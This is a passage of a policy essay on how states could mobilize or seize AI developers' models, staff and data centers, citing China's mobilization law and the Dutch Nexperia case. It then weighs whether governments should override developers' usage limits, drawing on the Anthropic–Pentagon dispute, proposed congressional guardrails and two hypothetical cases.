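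The standing committee of China's legislature decides whether to mobilize. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the military commission can act first and report to the committee at the same time. Development interests are new to the mobilization law as a ground for mobilizing, but a separate defense law has included them since 2021. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) also treats unity and security as new grounds, but both are already in the 2010 law's statement of purpose, as translated into Japanese in JETRO's *中華人民共和国国防動員法（仮訳）* (2026). The term "development interests" is vague enough to cover a trade blockade or a cutoff of AI chips.

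The draft revision of April 2026, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), shows how the system would apply to technology. Local governments could requisition "civilian resources" once stockpiles ran short. The draft defined these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which fits data centers well but model weights poorly. Elsewhere, though, it would require companies that develop, make or repair military goods to keep reserves of data and software, and require their suppliers to give them priority. A company that refused or deliberately delayed a military purchase could be fined and compelled to fulfill it.

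Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 would also have to perform defense service during a mobilization. Some people would be exempt, and the age limits would not apply to people with certain specialist skills. Supporting military operations counts as defense service, so officials could plausibly assign an AI researcher to a military project.

Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reports that the adopted version also brings emerging technologies into the mobilization system. Datenna, which sells research on Chinese firms, concludes that no meaningful legal barrier remains between a Chinese company's data and the military. That conclusion goes further than the April draft, whose article on data provided only for the state to set up a data support system for mobilization. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Samantha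 Hoffman argues more carefully from the draft that the law treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilize. She infers this from the text, since China has not publicly ordered a mobilization under the law.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even without a mobilization. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Other articles let intelligence officers ask for help and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Western governments often cite Article 7 as proof that a Chinese company must hand over anything an intelligence agency wants. The Chinese government denies that it makes companies collect data abroad in breach of local law. Article 7 does not mention model weights or say what kind of help a company must give, but an agency could easily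 read it as covering the weights and whatever help it wants.

No published order under either law has forced an AI developer to hand over or change a model. That is weak evidence that China does not use such powers, because intelligence requests are secret and a Chinese company is unlikely to challenge one in open court. The state can also influence a developer without a formal order, including through licenses, subsidies and Communist Party committees inside companies.

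### The Nexperia case

In September 2025, in peacetime, the Dutch government took partial control of Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes simple chips carmakers use in very large numbers. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia indirectly since 2019. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

On September 30 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year. The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips, but normal production could continue (Government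 of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

The government said it feared Europe would lose technological knowledge, and accused Zhang of improperly moving assets and technology to another company he owned. American pressure may also have mattered. Wingtech was already on a US trade blacklist, and court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid similar restrictions. On September 29, the day before Karremans acted, the United States extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

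The minister's order froze Nexperia, but a court case under ordinary company law did more to change who ran it. Nexperia's other executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialized business court in Amsterdam, which found "well founded reasons to doubt" the way chief executive Zhang was managing the company, as reported in Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The court suspended him and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator, which took away the owner's votes.

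China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of its products to China for packaging and testing. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the head office then stopped sending wafers to the subsidiary.

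In early November, after a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after 50 days. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a "constructive step" in response to Chinese goodwill. Braun reported in *State Intervention Paused* that Nexperia said it still had enough wafers, despite continuing management problems in China.

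Suspending the minister's order did not return the company to Wingtech, because the court's measures were separate. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang out of office. The minister's order was due to run for only a year, so it would have ended in September 2026 even without the suspension.

An order like the one the Dutch government imposed on Nexperia could stop an AI developer from moving its researchers, patents or model weights to a foreign owner. The order would have to come before the transfer, because a foreign subsidiary that already had a copy of the weights could keep using it. The Dutch government controlled decisions at Nexperia's head office but could not enforce them at a factory in Guangdong.

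### Weights, staff and data centers abroad

A state can pass laws about its citizens and companies anywhere, but it can normally enforce them only on its own territory, and foreign courts may refuse to enforce them. In 1942 an English judge gave effect to a decree by which Norway's exiled government had requisitioned Norwegian ships, because Britain and Norway were allies. In 1953 another English judge refused to follow that decision and held that a wartime Dutch decree had not transferred gold held in London.

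Storing weights abroad gives a developer little protection if its managers are at home. Suppose a French developer keeps its only copy in a data center in Norway. French law covers any company with its headquarters in France, so the French government could order the managers to send the file and prosecute them if they refused. If the Norwegian authorities forbade the transfer, the company would have to break one of the two countries' laws. Nexperia's Chinese managers faced a similar choice between obeying the Chinese government and obeying the company's headquarters in Nijmegen.

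A government that seizes a local data center may still be unable to use a foreign developer's model running there. The British government, for example, could requisition the building and the servers under emergency regulations, but an American developer could keep the encryption keys in California. If the model was already running on a customer's own machines, the government might get a usable copy, but not the next version.

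Governments have more difficulty compelling staff abroad than obtaining files. French requisitions can apply to French citizens living abroad, but France could do little to an engineer in San Francisco who ignored one, because countries generally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. A developer can also face orders from two governments because of where its staff work. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so Britain could give orders to the British company and its London researchers, while the United States could give orders to the parent, which controls most of the computing power.

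Most governments have no leading AI developer, no model weights and few large data centers. They rent access to models that run in other countries, and none of these laws would stop the developer or its home government from cutting them off. The US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how quickly that can happen. Such a government can stockpile chips and download models with published weights. It could then run those models for its military without the developer's help, and a developer that objected could do little except sue over the license.

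## Should governments be able to override a developer's limits?

Countries differ on whether a government may legally override an AI developer's limits, but their laws don't settle whether it should. Supporters of an override power mainly cite democratic accountability, while opponents cite the risks of error and abuse. Several members of Congress would rather write the limits into law.

A government overrides a developer's limit when it makes the developer supply its model for a use the developer has refused. Ending its purchases from the developer is a milder step, because the developer loses a customer but keeps its limits. Many arguments from the Anthropic dispute support only the milder step.

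### The case for an override

The argument for allowing an override starts from the premise that elected governments answer for the use of force, which almost nobody in the dispute rejects. Voters can remove a president who wages a foolish war, but not the head of an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should take part in them.

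The next premise is that a supplier's veto hands part of that decision to people nobody elected. The Pentagon maintains that private companies should not be able to restrict military operations, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. After Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, AFPI senior fellow Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wanted "those most accountable to the American people" to set the terms of war.

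A developer's refusal can amount to a veto if the government has no other supplier. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic was the only leading developer approved for classified military networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Its refusal in February therefore came close to a veto over some classified work. By March, officials were planning to move that work to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the refusal mattered much less.

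Amodei answered that his two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use, not particular operations. That difference is real in principle, but somebody has to decide whether a given drone or database falls under an exception. If the developer's interpretation counts, the developer ends up judging particular operations.

The last premise is that armed forces cannot plan around a tool that a supplier may withhold. Thayer thought Lin gave too little weight to this "operational uncertainty". A limit in a signed contract creates little uncertainty, since officers can plan around a known restriction as they do around the weight limit of a bridge. The uncertainty comes from vague wording and from future versions of the model, which the developer may train differently.

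Planning also matters when the government acts abruptly. Twenty-two former senior military officials, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, supported Anthropic in the California case. They warned that "sudden uncertainty" about a technology built into military platforms could put soldiers at risk during operations. Their point and Thayer's support long notice periods and a duty to keep supplying the model during a transition, which Amodei had offered to do at nominal cost.

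Thayer also conceded that a company may "decline its business" with the government. If so, his premises justify replacing Anthropic but not conscripting it. His colleague O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, came closer to a case for compulsion. She argued that a company that sells into the defense system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then "decide when the country may or may not use that technology". But her argument relies on the company's choice to enter the market, so it would not apply to a developer that had never sold to the military, even if the country needed its model just as badly. A case for compulsion needs the further premise that the government has an urgent need that no willing supplier can meet.

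### The case against

Developers have tested their models for longer than any customer and have seen more of their failures. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A group of AI scientists took the same view in a brief excerpted in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, so the concern is not limited to one company.

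A developer's knowledge of where its model fails is a good reason for the government to listen, but it does not clearly entitle the developer to the final say. An aircraft maker knows its planes better than the air force does, and a commander may still decide that a mission justifies flying one in bad weather. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons would also be much weaker if the models improved enough. He thought such weapons "may prove critical" one day and offered to help make them more reliable, an offer he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

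Amodei's objection to surveillance is different, because the danger there is that the model works well. He argued that where mass surveillance of Americans is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. Intercepting everyone's calls without a warrant would generally be illegal, but buying records of where their phones have been may not be.

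ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the two civil liberties groups filed with a brief in the D.C. Circuit, describes how the military buys Americans' location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. The military also bought location data collected through ordinary apps, including a popular Muslim prayer app. The main statute on stored communications dates from 1986 and restricts what agencies can demand from phone and internet companies, but not what they can buy from data brokers. An AI model could match anonymous location data to names and combine it with browsing records and social media posts far faster than analysts could.

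The two groups add that officials often decide in secret what the law allows. For nearly a decade the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a statute covering records "relevant" to an investigation. People who suspect surveillance struggle to challenge it in court, because the government argues that they cannot prove it watched them, or that the case would expose state secrets. This seems to me the best reason to distrust an "any lawful use" clause, though it applies much more to surveillance than to weapons.

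A company's refusal can check government abuse when the public and the courts don't know enough to do so. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the telephone company Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. The refusal protected Qwest's customers but did not end the program, and the public learned of it only years later. A usage policy may be an even weaker check, because the developer of a model like Claude Gov cannot see how the government uses it. A company's limits can also change with its owners, its finances or its chief executive's views. Removing the check would still make abuse easier, because officials would no longer have to find a willing supplier.

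Opponents also warn that coercion will drive companies away from defense work. *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by TechNet and three other technology associations, predicts that companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, generally on commercial terms, because that is quicker and cheaper than commissioning their own. The associations argue that selling to the government becomes riskier for everyone if a dispute over those terms can end in a blacklisting.

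There is little evidence of an exodus so far, since Anthropic's rivals signed and Anthropic wanted to stay. Staff have had some effect in the past, as when Google let a contract to analyze drone footage lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, but Google later returned to military work. The associations were also writing about blacklisting, which a company can avoid by never selling to the Pentagon. Refusing to sell would not protect it from a DPA order, so compulsion might instead discourage people from building certain systems in the United States at all.

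In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that Congress passed the Act for emergencies and national security, not to "extort American companies" that refuse to help with surveillance or "killer robots". They predicted that using it this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus in support of a strong DPA" and weaken the country in its competition with China. The consensus survived in at least one House committee, which approved the DPA Modernization Act without a dissenting vote in April. But that bill would also narrow Title I, so the senators may have been partly right.

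### Letting Congress set the rules

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the limits on military AI, whereas both sides assume that either the Pentagon or the developer must do so. He says the threat to use the DPA strengthened his case, because the values built into military AI matter too much to leave to "a Cold War-era production statute". Congress is elected, which answers the objection to a private veto, and it can restrict the executive, which partly answers the objection to "any lawful use".

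Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on March 17, less than three weeks after Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI:

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from
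- to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The defense secretary could waive only the rule on autonomous weapons, for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system was no more error-prone than trained human operators doing the same job. He would then have five days to notify Congress. "Wherever the data came from" is a paraphrase, but the provision clearly covers the purchased records that worried Amodei and the civil liberties groups.

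Other Democrats worked on their own versions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a named human decision-maker with practical power to stop the system for lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and other "high-consequence decisions", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that by early March Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits and looking to include them in the annual defense bill.

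The defense bill picked up some of this. Slotkin had expected the Senate committee's text to include her limits, and in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* she took their inclusion as a sign of agreement between the parties. But the text the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June mostly follows a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that it would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and require people to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is weakest on domestic surveillance, where existing law leaves the largest gap and the other Democratic proposals are more specific. The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own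 directive.

These proposals restrict the government as a customer. Slotkin's bill would not require developers to supply AI for the uses that remain legal, so a company with stricter limits could still refuse, and people would again argue over whether a private company should have a veto. Congress could add a duty to supply, but that would authorize the government to override developers' limits, and opponents would want much firmer limits on the government in exchange.

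The usual reply is that Congress will not act in time. Congress had not finished the defense bill more than nine months after Hegseth's three-day ultimatum. In late October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put strong limits in the bill. Meanwhile, Liang notes that Trump told the Pentagon in June to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. At a hearing, Slotkin told Pentagon nominees that there was "really no law" on military AI and blamed both parties in Congress.

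Congressional delay does not by itself show that the executive should decide in the meantime. Until Congress acts, the parties can rely on a contract, which both must agree to. Senator Gary Peters made a similar point in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), complaining that the administration had signed a contract and was now trying to break it. Who decides in the meantime also affects how soon Congress acts, because the Pentagon has little reason to ask lawmakers for clear authority unless it needs the developer's consent.

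### A refusal during an attack

Suppose a foreign power is firing waves of missiles at American cities from mobile launchers. Human operators cannot check targets fast enough to stop the next wave. The military wants an AI model to find the launch crews and direct strikes on them without human approval. The developer's policy forbids this. Its engineers would need a night to adapt the system, and they refuse to help.

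The case for an override is strongest here. The attack is public, so voters can judge the president's response. No other supplier could step in by morning, so the refusal is close to a veto, and the military had no chance to plan around it. O'Neill's complaint about a company deciding whether the country may defend itself fits this case far better than it fits Anthropic's actual dispute.

The attack is the hardest case for the idea that a developer's refusal is a useful check, because officials are not hiding an abuse and the people at risk are the ones the government is supposed to protect. The worry about driving firms away also seems minor compared with the loss of a city, and the gaps in privacy law hardly matter.

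The developer's knowledge of its model matters even more when the country is under attack. An unreliable model is still unreliable then, and it might strike a convoy of refugees instead of a launcher. But in peacetime the alternative to an autonomous strike is a slower one that a human has checked, whereas during an attack it may be another wave of missiles. A commander who knows the model's error rate can weigh the risk of a mistaken strike against the risk of more missiles. The developer should have to disclose what it knows, but it is hard to see why it should decide whether the model is used.

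Congress cannot hold hearings overnight, so its rules help only if they already exist. The secretary could sign Slotkin's waiver quickly, since he notifies Congress afterwards. But to certify the error rate he would need results from realistic tests, and nobody could produce those for a system adapted that night. Her standard also compares the system with human operators under equivalent conditions, which gives little guidance when humans are too slow to do the job. The military would also find its own assurances harder to keep. During the strikes on Iran in March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, promised that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot.

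An override therefore seems defensible in this case if it covers only the attack and ends when the attack does. Because the argument depends on the emergency, it cannot justify the government keeping the adapted system afterwards without the developer's consent or a new law.

### A demand to watch the population in peacetime

Now suppose no attack is under way. The Pentagon has bought location and browsing records covering most American adults. It asks a developer for a model that will identify everyone who attended certain protests, map their contacts and rank them by how likely they are to cause trouble. Government lawyers have concluded in a classified opinion that this is lawful, because the department bought the data. The developer refuses.

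The accountability premise is weakest when the government wants to monitor protesters in secret. Voters cannot judge a program they do not know about, and the program would give officials a list of the people most likely to organize against them. An election is a poor safeguard if the government can use the program to weaken its opponents before the vote. AFPI's argument also barely applies to monitoring protesters, because it concerns "the terms of war".

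The planning premise also fails, because a six-month delay to the project would not be disastrous. The government has time to look for another supplier or ask Congress for permission. If every supplier refuses, that might be a sign that the project is bad, though the companies could all be wrong.

The case also weakens the developer's argument from technical expertise. Its engineers may know that the model will misidentify some people, but if the model made very few mistakes, the program would be more dangerous. The developer's objection would then be a moral one, on which it has no more expertise than anyone else. Its refusal deserves protection because a free society should not normally conscript people into watching their neighbors, whether or not they have any technical insight.

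A developer's refusal is still an unreliable protection, because a rival might accept the work or the developer might define surveillance narrowly. As a further reason for clear rules, the ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under the main foreign intelligence surveillance law. That information can include Americans' messages to people abroad.

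Congress has time to write such rules in this case, and Slotkin's bill would forbid the project with no waiver. But the bill covers only the Defense Department, while the FBI and the immigration agencies also buy Americans' data. Congress could also fail as a check because its majority may belong to the president's party and dislike the same protesters. If Congress authorized the program, the developer could no longer object that nobody elected had made the decision, but many people would still want the developer to be free to refuse.

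Under the "any lawful use" clause, a developer that wants to help against the missiles must also give up its right to refuse to help with the list of protesters, unless the law already forbids such a list. Slotkin's bill separates the two cases by allowing a waiver for weapons but not for surveillance, and a contract could do the same.
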